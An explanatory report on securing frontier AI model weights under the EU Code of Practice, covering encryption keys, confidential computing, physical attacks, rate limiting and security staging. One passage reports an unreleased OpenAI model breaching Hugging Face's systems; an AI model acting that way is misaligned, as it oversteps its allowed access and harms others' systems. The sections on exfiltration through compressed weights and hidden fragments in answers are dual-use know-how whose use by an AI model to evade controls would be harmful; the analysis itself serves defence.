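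The Code also calls for storing the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a small security chip in a single computer, or a protected function inside its main processor. It can hold a key that other software cannot read. When the computer starts, each program in the start-up sequence takes a digital fingerprint of the next one, and the TPM stores the results. The company can set the TPM to release the key only if these fingerprints match the expected ones. An attacker then doesn't get the key by moving the disk to another computer or by starting the original computer with altered software.

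A TPM is far too slow to decrypt a terabyte of weights, so companies usually use two keys, in a method called envelope encryption. The main processor quickly encrypts the weights with a data key, and a second key, which stays in secure hardware, encrypts the data key.

Large data centres often keep such keys in a hardware security module (HSM) instead, a separate, tamper-resistant device that serves many computers over a network. An HSM can require two administrators to approve the use of a key, log every request, and cut off one server without affecting the others. A TPM is good at checking whether a particular computer is in the expected state, while an HSM is better at controlling who may use a key across thousands of machines, so a provider with a large service has good reason to use both.

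The Code names only the TPM, so a Signatory that relied on HSMs alone would be replacing a listed measure and would have to justify this in its Model Report. That should be easy, since RAND recommends developing HSM-like devices with an interface designed for machine learning, as part of the research it considers necessary for SL5, its highest security level.

Secure hardware does little to protect model weights if an attacker can change the rules for using their decryption key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives an example. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud service, finds the encrypted weights and the name of their key, and edits the access policy. The attacker can then use the cloud's own key service to decrypt them without breaking the encryption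 or removing the key from the hardware.

The owner can run its own key service on its own machines, which rules out that policy edit, but it must then build the service securely and protect its connection to the cloud. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An attacker who took over an administrator account while the service was offline would be unable to request the keys.

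### Decrypting only into working memory

A server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Appendix 4.2 allows this only "for legitimate use to non-persistent memory", which loses its contents without power. A decrypted file on a disk can survive for years and turn up in a backup or on discarded equipment. The company also has to switch off functions that automatically write memory to disk, such as crash reports that save the contents of a program's memory.

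Non-persistent memory can, under some conditions, keep its contents after a reset, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). The survey also found that designs for protected graphics chips often did not clear memory between programs. It is therefore safer to overwrite the memory when the model stops running.

A popular model rarely stops running, so its weights may sit unencrypted in memory for weeks. An intruder who controls the server during that time can read them without the disk or the decryption key.

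### Confidential computing and attestation

Methods exist for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for large models, so the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts this environment's memory with keys that the operating system never has, so even an administrator with full control of the operating system should see only encrypted data.

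The Code requires these environments to be "attested", which means that the hardware can prove to a distant computer what code it is running. In a typical design, this happens in five steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the environment starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the code loaded into it.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint.
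4. The key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches code the company has approved.
5. If both are correct, the service sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this environment can open it.

If someone adds code to the program to copy the weights, the program's fingerprint changes and it never receives the key. But attestation shows only which code is running, not whether it is safe. An approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass every check. An attacker who breaks into the system that builds the program can also insert code that leaks the weights before anyone approves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results.

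Large models run mainly on AI chips rather than the server's main processor, so the protected environment has to include those chips and the connections to them. *CloakLM* (2026), which studies the theft of weights from running services, describes ordinary set-ups in which weights travel to the AI chips unencrypted. It considers attacks by other customers on the same infrastructure, by a hostile chip on the same internal network, and by someone with physical access. It treats confidential computing as a defence against physical access, provided the protection covers the whole chain of trusted devices.

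Nvidia has supported confidential computing on its AI chips since the generation that includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) of IBM Research and Ohio State University point out that outsiders struggle to check how good the protection is, because parts of the design are proprietary and undocumented. A Signatory that relies on it has to take some of Nvidia's security claims on trust.

### How much it slows a model down

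In mid-2024 RAND called confidential computing "not production-ready" for protecting weights, although its experts overwhelmingly agreed it was the strategic next step. Speed is no longer a good general reason to avoid it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports that it reduced the amount of text an H100 could process in a given time by 4 to 8%. The loss shrank as the chip handled more or longer requests at once. Tests for *EnclaveX* (2026) showed the same pattern on the newer H200.

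The most detailed figures are for Nvidia's B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the performance of the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off.

| Use of the B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One chip, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| One chip, adjusted software | Under 1% in most tests |
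| Four chips, longer answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight chips, longer answers | About 3% |
| Eight chips, short answers | About 14% |
| Eight chips, training | 10 to 13% |

The calculations themselves hardly slow down, but each instruction that the server sends to the AI chip takes about 12 microseconds longer through an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, so each step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. Encrypting the traffic between chips causes a further slowdown, which software changes cannot remove. It affects training the most because the chips exchange so much data.

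These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the protection would slow a frontier model. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, tested a single server, while the largest models may run across several. They also did not test whether the protection holds. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) adds that a larger model can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests once the protection is on. A provider may therefore need more spare machines for busy periods than the average slowdown suggests.

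### Physical attacks and guarded sites

In 2025 researchers published several practical ways for someone with physical access to a machine to attack its trusted execution environment. The best known, TEE.fail, works against the latest server technology from Intel and AMD. Researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology attached a small device to the server's memory and recovered secret keys, including the keys that sign attestations. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the parts cost less than $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The outside attacker defined in the Code has up to EUR 1 million and could afford the parts, so the main obstacle is getting physical access to the machine.

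*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a similar attack to how current processors encrypt memory. Manufacturers can fix this only by changing the hardware, and companies will be using the affected servers for years.

The theft of signing keys is especially serious because the attacker can then sign false statements about what a machine is running. *πCreds* (2026) says this "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". *TEE.fail* also used stolen keys to pass Nvidia's checks while running AI programs with no protection. A key service that trusted any genuine chip might send the key for the weights to such a machine. The service should accept only machines that the company has entered in its own records, since an attacker can buy a genuine server and work on it undisturbed.

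Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Guards and locks therefore have to protect against them. Appendix 4.2 requires providers to restrict access to data centres and "other sensitive working environments" to the people who need it, and to inspect these sites regularly for unauthorised people or devices. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to physical attacks.

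The Code does not specify how often "regular" is. RAND's SL3 benchmark is somewhat more specific. It calls for a data centre that is guarded or locked at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, and routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorised devices. An inspection that covers the rooms but not the inside of the servers would miss a device attached to the memory. Technicians whose job includes opening servers are the hardest people to stop, which is a good reason to have them work in pairs.

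Some attacks may not require entry. *Kraken* (2026) describes experiments in which a consumer graphics card running a language model gave off revealing signals that could be picked up at a distance. RAND does not call for protection against the simplest attacks of this kind until SL4, the level designed to defend against state-backed groups.

### What "as appropriate" leaves to the provider

Under Appendix 4.2, weights are to be "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate", and providers are to implement confidential computing "as appropriate". In the first case, "always" leaves little room for storing unencrypted weights, so "as appropriate" is better read as allowing a choice of method, such as whether to encrypt each file or the whole disk.

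The phrase lets a provider choose whether to use confidential computing. But what is "appropriate" depends on the systemic risk, so a provider cannot leave it out merely because it is inconvenient. The objective of preventing unauthorised access to weights during use has no such qualification, so a provider that does not use confidential computing must still prevent that access in some other way.

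Whether a provider can justify leaving out confidential computing depends mostly on which attackers it plans for. RAND includes confidential computing in its benchmark from SL4 upwards, so a provider whose Security Goal extends only to criminal groups and insiders can argue that strict limits on server access are enough. A provider that expects foreign intelligence services to attack would find the omission much harder to justify, at least on chips that support confidential computing.

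Not all AI chips support confidential computing. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter written under the name elsiejang1, reported that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs (unrelated to the TPM), did not yet support it. The newsletter is undated, and Google may have added support since. It also notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. If a provider runs the same weights on protected and unprotected chips, a thief will target the unprotected ones, so the provider needs other strong controls there or should keep its most dangerous models off them.

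Cost is a weak argument against confidential computing for online services, where the slowdown can be as low as 1 to 3%, but a stronger one for training. If a training run uses EUR 500 million of computing (an invented figure), a slowdown of at least 10% adds at least EUR 50 million. The Code's recitals call for measures in proportion to the risk, so a provider could reasonably train a moderately capable model without confidential computing. That argument weakens if the finished model could help someone build a biological weapon.

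### Which attackers get through

The controls in Appendix 4.2 work against very different people, and most do nothing against someone who is already past the point they protect.

| Attacker | Most useful control | How the attacker may still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who steals a disk or finds an exposed backup | Encryption, with the key elsewhere | Finding a copy that nobody encrypted or registered |
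| Someone who intercepts a transfer | Encrypting the weights before sending them | Stealing the key at either end |
| An intruder with administrator rights on a running server | Confidential computing | Using a flaw in the approved code, or changing the rules of the key service |
| A visitor or cleaner in the data centre | Restricted access and inspections | Attaching a device that inspectors overlook |

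An engineer with permission to use the weights is harder to stop, because encryption offers no protection against someone entitled to decrypt them. She can get the key because the system cannot distinguish a copy for an experiment from a copy for a competitor. The registry may record the copy, and an alert may follow if she uses a private device.

Confidential computing helps protect the weights from an employee with permission to access them only if the company changes what that permission allows. The employee could send requests to a model inside a protected environment and receive its answers without being able to read the weights. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the company itself might have no direct access to the weights from the start of training onwards. This would slow research because some experiments require reading or changing individual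 parameters. Someone also has to approve the code that runs inside the environment, and that person could approve a program that leaks the weights. Requiring two people to approve the code would remove much of this risk.

A cloud company that hosts the model poses a different risk, because it owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the software that the provider's software runs on. Encrypting stored weights protects them from the host only if the host cannot use the key, so a provider that keeps its keys in the host's key service still has to trust the host. Confidential computing is the only measure in Appendix 4.2 designed for a machine whose operator the provider does not trust. But the host's staff have the physical access that the 2025 attacks require.

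A provider cannot post its own guards in every data centre it rents, but it can negotiate contracts that limit who may enter, require inspections and let independent auditors check these measures. Some hosts also design their systems so that their own staff cannot log in to customers' machines. Amazon says its Nitro system works this way, and according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an outside firm has verified the design. The Signatory remains responsible under the Code wherever the weights are, so the provider should run its most capable models elsewhere if a host refuses these contract terms.

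## Securing networks and the interfaces that reach the weights

Most employees of an AI company never handle its model weights, but many of them log in to systems that an intruder could use to reach the weights. Appendix 4.1 of the Code covers these everyday systems, such as staff accounts, laptops and email. Appendix 4.3 covers the much smaller set of programs and people that work directly with the weights.

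### Ordinary office security

| Objective in Appendix 4.1 | Listed measures |
|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised network access | Limits on sharing devices and accounts, strong passwords, multi-factor authentication, strong access-management tools, 802.1x, zero trust, wireless networks as well protected as wired ones, separate guest networks |
| Reduce the risk of social engineering (tricking staff) | Email filters for suspicious attachments, links and other phishing attempts |
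| Reduce the risk from malware and portable devices | Policies on removable media, such as USB sticks |
| Reduce the risk of attackers exploiting flaws or running malicious code | Regular software updates and patch management |

Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity beyond a password. Any kind satisfies the Code, though some are much weaker than others. If an engineer types a code from their phone into a fake login page, the attacker can enter it on the real page seconds later. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the genuine site. RAND accepts text messages and phone apps at SL1, its lowest security level, but calls for hardware keys for sensitive access from SL2 upwards.

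802.1x is a standard for admitting devices to a network. A visitor who plugs a laptop into a network socket gets no connection until a central server has verified the device or its user. Zero trust deals with an intruder who is already inside. Older networks often let a computer open internal systems just because it was in the office. Under zero trust, each request is checked separately, so taking over a receptionist's laptop doesn't open the research servers. RAND ties zero trust to the stages of a US government maturity model and expects the "Advanced" stage at SL3. The Code doesn't specify a stage, so a company could claim to have zero trust after fairly modest changes.

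These controls matter because attackers can reach the data centre by first targeting staff. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010, a targeted phishing campaign compromised trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies. Phishing could also expose model weights if it captured the login of an engineer who can run programs on the servers that hold them. Encryption would not stop an intruder using that login, because they would look like a legitimate user.

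According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch became available. A company could update every work device promptly and still suffer this attack, unless it also stopped staff from reaching sensitive systems from their own computers. The Code requires "regular" updates but sets no deadline. RAND's example for SL3 is a deadline for critical updates of two days on personal devices and seven on production systems, with no access for devices that miss it.

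Email filtering is the only listed measure against social engineering, and it doesn't stop an attacker who phones staff while posing as the IT department. A provider whose Security Goal covers attacks by ten professionals working for several months would need further measures, such as phishing drills and a rule that the help desk never resets a login based on a phone call alone.

### What interface-access means

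The Code's glossary does not define "interface-access". Since Appendix 4.3 concerns weights "while in use", the term is best read as any way of working with the weights without having a copy of the file. For example, an inference server loads the weights and returns answers to customers. An evaluation tool sends the model thousands of test questions and records the scores. A research notebook, where a researcher types code and sees the result at once, may let her print any parameter.

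An interface that looks harmless can still expose the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one parameter at a time. A short program can copy a model by calling the function a trillion times.

The first objective in Appendix 4.3 is to prevent unnecessary access. The company must explicitly authorise only the software and people that need the weights, enforce this through multi-factor authentication, and check the list at least every six months. Software cannot tap a security key, so presumably the person who starts or installs it must authenticate. With the six-monthly check alone, a contractor whose project ended the day after a check could keep access for almost six months, so the company should also remove permissions whenever someone changes jobs. RAND allows nobody persistent access at SL3.

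The second objective concerns flaws in the interface software. A security team must review the code thoroughly, and/or automated tools must review it to at least the highest standard the company applies to other sensitive code. Because the Code joins these options with "and/or", automated review alone is enough. But the standard is relative, so a company that reviews all its sensitive code badly may review this code badly too, at least until it has to show that it meets its Security Goal. RAND's SL3 benchmark also requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a delay of about a day so that others can notice a malicious change.

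The Code also requires a limit on how many people have "non-hardened" access, meaning access through tools that do little to prevent copying, but it gives no number. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run arbitrary code under an output limit, 50 work freely with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

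### The arithmetic of rate limiting

The remaining objective is to reduce the risk of exfiltration by hardening interfaces, "using methods such as output rate limiting". A rate limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. It works unusually well for weights because they are far larger than secrets such as passwords, which fit in any message. The trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

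Compression weakens the limit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They compressed a small 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After they retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before compression. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they found that even 0.1 bits per parameter preserved the weights closely, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

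| Outbound limit | Full file (8 bits per parameter) | 1.15 bits per parameter | 0.1 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 32 hours | 3 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 4.4 months | 12 days |

The middle column is a reasonable planning assumption, and the last is closer to a worst case. In the same study, a model with 7 billion parameters did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it was also retrained much less. RAND had already advised companies in 2024 to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size.

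A limit on outgoing data has to apply to the total across all connections, because an attacker can send parts of the weights through many servers at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server had its own limit of 100 kilobits per second, the full file would leave in 2.2 hours, compared with 2.5 years through a single server. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, hardware enforces the total limit, for example through cables of limited bandwidth, and the suggested cap is about 5% of the weights' size per year.

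A popular public service cannot meet such a cap from one site. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which adds up to 3 terabytes a day, or three times the size of the example model. RAND's cap would allow that model's servers to send out only about 50 gigabytes a year, so a single day's traffic would be 60 times the yearly limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limiting. Some called it incredibly useful and cheap, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Each view seems right for a different setting. A tight cap suits a research cluster that mostly needs to send out charts and scores, but an attacker on a large public service can hide in the legitimate traffic.

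Brown and colleagues also model how such hiding could work. An attacker who controls an inference server opens 200,000 fake customer accounts and hides fragments of the weights in the answers sent to them, using a tenth of the data sent. For a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, this takes about 6,000 days with text alone. Compressing the weights 32 times cuts it to 188 days. If the defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from about 0.2% to 83%. With one image per user per day, extracting the compressed model takes under four days. These inputs are rough guesses, and the results depend heavily on the daily chance of detection. But the estimates support a simple precaution, which is to generate images and sound on separate servers so that the machines holding the language model send out only text.

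Another defence is to check the model's answers. A language model picks each word partly at random, and a second server that knows the random seed can repeat the choice. Rinberg and colleagues used this to detect answers that the real model would not have produced. Tiny numerical differences between machines still let an attacker hide some data in the answers, but on a model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the traffic could be used this way. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They did not test a model near frontier size, and the method works only if the attacker does not also control the checking server.

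Rinberg and colleagues add that a leak taking months or years may not matter, since the model could be worthless by the time the theft is complete. This is a good commercial argument, but it is weaker under the Code, which is about systemic risk, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous after customers have lost interest in it.

The Code gives rate limiting only as an example of how to harden interfaces, so a Signatory may use other methods, and the Code sets no figure for Signatories that do choose a limit. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had begun to restrict outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its weights, which makes it harder for a comparable company to argue that such limits are impractical.

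### Researchers who need direct access

RAND describes three kinds of hardened access for staff. Researchers can use a fixed set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. They can run any code in an environment that limits output. Or they can work on an isolated network without restrictions, in a room where nobody may bring electronic devices in or out.

The output limit most restricts interpretability research, which studies the numbers a model computes internally, called activations. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of one). That is 2 megabytes per token, so a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, which RAND gives as an example, would cover about 375 words of text. The researcher would have to analyse the activations where the weights are stored and export only the results. RAND acknowledges that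 popular software for debugging and interpretability fits none of its three options, because it gives full access to the weights.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go much further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending against the most capable state attackers. Interpretability work would take place inside sealed "weight enclaves" that run only tested and signed code. Data too large for the outbound limit would have to leave on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. The Code doesn't require anything this strict, but a provider that expects such attackers has to weigh these drawbacks.

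The size of each person's quota also has to depend on how many people have one. With a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per account, an intruder using one account would need 12 years to copy out the example model at 1.15 bits per parameter, but an intruder using 50 accounts would need about three months.

### Giving outside evaluators deep access

Appendix 3.4 of the Code, by contrast, requires that teams evaluating a model receive adequate access to it. This may include its activations, its gradients (numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would alter a result), and a version with few or no safety mitigations. Appendix 3.5 extends this to independent external evaluators. Such access can reveal abilities that a model conceals in its answers, but it also gives outsiders some tools that would help a thief. RAND warns that an engineer who can run a model with any scoring formula she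 chooses can easily extract the weights.

In practice, companies have mostly put security ahead of deeper access for evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party evaluations have only black-box access, in which evaluators send questions and see answers. The Code gives providers limited support for stopping at black-box access. Where deeper access creates a security risk, Appendix 3.4 requires the Signatory to take this into account and "implement appropriate security measures for the evaluations". The natural response is to make the access safer, though the phrase "as appropriate" leaves room to refuse a particular method that adds little to the evaluation.

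One safer arrangement is for evaluators to work on the provider's premises, using its hardware, under the same output limits as its own researchers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls on-site evaluation the preferred format but says it is currently unfeasible.

The other is a neutral, protected environment. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined placed an Anthropic model and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute in a secure enclave. The enclave ran only code that both sides had approved, so the institute never held the model and Anthropic never saw the questions. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours. This is encouraging for tests with secret questions, but it doesn't establish that the method would work for weeks of open-ended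 research with gradients, where evaluators keep changing their code and someone has to approve each change.

A model version without safety mitigations needs protection even if its weights stay secure, because someone who stole an evaluator's login could ask it for help with an attack. Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators to have appropriate information security protocols.

### Imitating a model through its answers

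A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model behaves somewhat like the original, but Brown and colleagues note that models distilled this way typically perform significantly worse.

Rate limits designed to protect weights hardly affect distillation, because it needs little data. A million 500-word answers total about 3 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the example model's size. Detecting distillation depends more on spotting unusual patterns of questions, including patterns spread across many accounts. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for monitoring for such patterns and blocking the queries involved. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, partly because others can use them for distillation.

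The Code never mentions distillation, and its security commitment probably does not cover it. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights or associated assets "from their secure storage", and the answers a customer receives were never in that storage. The best argument for including distillation is that Commitment 6 also concerns "unauthorised access", which could include someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names. Even then, no objective in Appendix 4 addresses what customers learn from answers they were allowed to receive.

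There is a reasonable case for treating distillation differently from theft, because a thief gets everything in the weights, including knowledge the model refuses to share, while an imitator gets only what the provider's filters let through. The case is weaker for general skills such as programming, which the provider sells openly and an imitator could later use for cyberattacks. A provider that considers this a serious risk can use the input and output monitoring listed under Commitment 5, but the Code does not specifically require providers to look for distillation.

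## Scaling security with capability and substituting other measures

Measure 6.2 lets a provider phase in the security measures listed in Appendix 4 as its model becomes more capable, and replace a listed measure with another that serves the same purpose. Some listed measures also include the words "as appropriate", which give the provider further discretion.

| Flexibility | What the provider may change | What stays fixed | What it must explain |
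|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | When a measure takes effect | Risks must remain acceptable as capabilities grow | The security it would need at each risk tier (in the Framework) |
| Substitution | The listed measure | The mitigation objective | How the replacement achieves the objective (in the Model Report) |
| "As appropriate" | Whether or how far to use the measure | The objective and the Security Goal | How its security as a whole meets the goal (in the Model Report) |

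### Staging security as capabilities grow

Measure 6.2 lets providers phase in security mitigations only "in line with the increase in model capabilities". Providers therefore cannot use a tight budget or late hardware delivery to justify postponing a measure that the model's current capabilities already require.

Planning has to start early, because the Security Goal must take account of expected capabilities as well as current ones. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, the process runs roughly as follows:

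1. The provider's Framework outlines the security that each risk tier would require.
2. It estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must give its assumptions.
3. During training it runs quick tests at trigger points, which it can set by time or by the amount of computing used.
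4. If the results suggest that a tier is near, it assesses the model more thoroughly and decides whether the risks will remain acceptable.
5. It puts the stronger security in place or holds the model back.

This works only if the provider looks further ahead than the time it needs to build its security. The Code's regular reviews cover only short periods. The yearly Framework assessment considers the next 12 months, and the Model Report describes plans for the next six. RAND's SL5 might take about five years to reach, so a provider that expects to need it has to rely on its timeline estimates, and the Code doesn't limit how far ahead those can extend.

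### A model that crosses a tier during training

Suppose a provider plans a 100-day training run and tests the model every ten days. The provider's Framework requires stronger security once a model can give novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and the upgrade takes 90 days. The model is below that threshold when tested on day 60 and above it on day 70.

If the provider starts the upgrade on day 70, it finishes on day 160, two months after training was due to end. It must either pause training or keep producing dangerous weights behind defences that are too weak under its own Framework. Copies saved between the two tests may already have the new ability. To be ready by day 60, the provider would have needed to start the upgrade 30 days before training began.

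The Code isn't clear about whether a provider may upgrade security after a model reaches a new risk tier. Measure 1.1 refers to mitigations that the provider would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached", which could mean that the provider may wait until then. But Measure 4.2 requires the provider to act before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. Security should therefore be ready before the model foreseeably reaches a new tier whenever theft at that tier would create an unacceptable risk. If the model reaches the tier unexpectedly, the provider has to stop until the risk is acceptable again, which limits the damage but doesn't secure copies that have already been stolen.

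OpenAI had to make such a decision in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI determined that another model in development, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. It then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). As of 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move many training and evaluation jobs to environments that met this standard. The new controls mainly limited what models could reach on the network, so they are better evidence about containing a model than about preventing its theft.

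Anthropic had prepared earlier for a lower threshold. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began strengthening protection before its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, required it, because it expected that a future model might. Strengthening protection early wastes money if the forecast is wrong, but it ensures that a more dangerous model is never left with the old defences.

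### Replacing a listed measure

Each of the 25 items in Appendix 4 states an objective and then, after the word "through", lists a measure in point (a). A provider can replace only the measure. For example, it could track copies of its weights without a central registry, but it would still have to know where they are.

A provider that replaces a listed measure must explain in its Model Report how the replacement achieves the same objective, but it does not have to prove that the listed measure was impossible or too expensive.

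Seven objectives require preventing something, such as unauthorised copying, while eight require only reducing a risk. Those eight are better read as requiring a replacement to work about as well as the listed measure, since recital (f) refers to alternatives with "equal or superior" outcomes. Read literally, they would allow a replacement that lowered the risk by only 1%.

Using a hardware security module instead of a Trusted Platform Module counts as a substitution because the Code introduces the Trusted Platform Module with "including", which marks a minimum, even though the same item also says "as appropriate". To show that the replacement prevents unauthorised access to the weights, the Model Report should explain who can use the keys, how the device resists their extraction, and what mechanism verifies that a server requesting a key is running unaltered software. A key in an ordinary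 file on the same server as the weights would fail, because anyone who took over the server would get both.

The Code lists bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find and report security flaws, for systems that face the public internet. The objective is to validate the integrity of network software. A provider without a bounty could instead hire several independent teams to attack those systems throughout the year, but the teams would have to do more than the red-teaming (simulated attacks) that Appendix 4.5 already requires separately. An address where outsiders may report flaws without payment would not be enough, because the appendix already requires such a channel under a separate objective.

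The bounty measure applies "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", so a provider might also argue that it needs no bounty. That argument could be reasonable for a model used only inside one company, with no public-facing systems, but it is weak for a popular online service. Either way, the provider has to validate its software somehow.

### What "appropriate" requires

Five of the 25 listed measures contain the phrase "as appropriate". They concern encryption, confidential computing, external security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. A provider that reasonably uses less of one of these is not deviating from the list, so it does not have to give the specific justification that a substitution requires. It must still explain how its defences meet the Security Goal, and under Measure 10.1 it must keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks. Providers can therefore use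 this kind of flexibility more easily than any other without attracting attention.

The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider may meet this standard through best practice (the methods its peers accept as working best), the state of the art, or more innovative methods. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and by definition goes beyond best practice.

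On these definitions alone, a provider could often comply by matching its competitors. Recital (a) sets a stricter standard, under which appropriate measures "often require" at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Hardly any security measure can conclusively rule out theft. A provider could not, for example, leave out confidential computing solely because most competitors had not yet adopted it.

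Recital (c) limits the burden by requiring mitigation to be proportionate to the systemic risk, not to the provider's budget. An expensive measure may therefore still be proportionate for a dangerous model.

### Small providers and "similarly safe" models

Commitment 6, which covers security, contains no concessions for small providers. Recital (h) calls for simplified ways of compliance for small and medium enterprises and small mid-caps, which EU law defines partly by headcount (fewer than 250 and fewer than 750 employees, respectively). Other parts of the Code let these companies provide less detail in Model Reports and use simpler governance, and the AI Office may help them with external evaluation and monitoring after release.

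The purpose of the commitment weighs against using recital (h) to justify a lighter version of Appendix 4 for small companies, because a stolen model is equally dangerous however many people built it. A small company can still choose measures that suit its size. For example, a fully remote firm has no office network on which to install 802.1x, the standard for admitting devices, so it could instead check each laptop before it connects to company systems.

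Classifying a model as "similarly safe or safer" doesn't reduce the provider's obligations under Commitment 6 either. A model qualifies for a given risk if it does no better on relevant benchmarks than a reference model whose risks the provider has found acceptable, and the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Some models from before the Code can also serve as references. The provider can then skip some external evaluations, regular report updates and publications.

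For example, a provider might make a smaller, cheaper version of its private flagship model. The smaller model may be similarly safe, but its weights still need protection. If the flagship's risks are acceptable only because its weights are well guarded, keeping the smaller model on a poorly secured server would undermine the claim that the two are similarly safe. The full exemption in Commitment 6 instead depends on a comparison with models that anyone can download.

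### Security levels in company frameworks

Google has the clearest public link between capability and security. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, recommends a level for each of its critical capability thresholds:

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Those actors are unlikely to be capable thieves |
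| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation can limit the harm |
| Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly and social defences may work |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 | A thief could reach far greater capabilities in a short time |

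The numbers refer to the aims of RAND's levels, not to the measures RAND lists for them. Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Every Security Goal under the Code must cover both groups, but RAND's level for stopping them is SL3. Google's reason for choosing 2+ in the first row is also weak, because the people who steal a model may not be the people who use it. For example, a skilled criminal group could sell the weights to a less skilled one. Google adds that its actual security may commonly exceed these recommendations.

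The framework also lets Google proceed below the recommended level if it considers its security adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models no better. If every company reasoned this way, the security of the least careful one would become the standard. Under the Code, a competitor's weak security does not justify lowering one's own.

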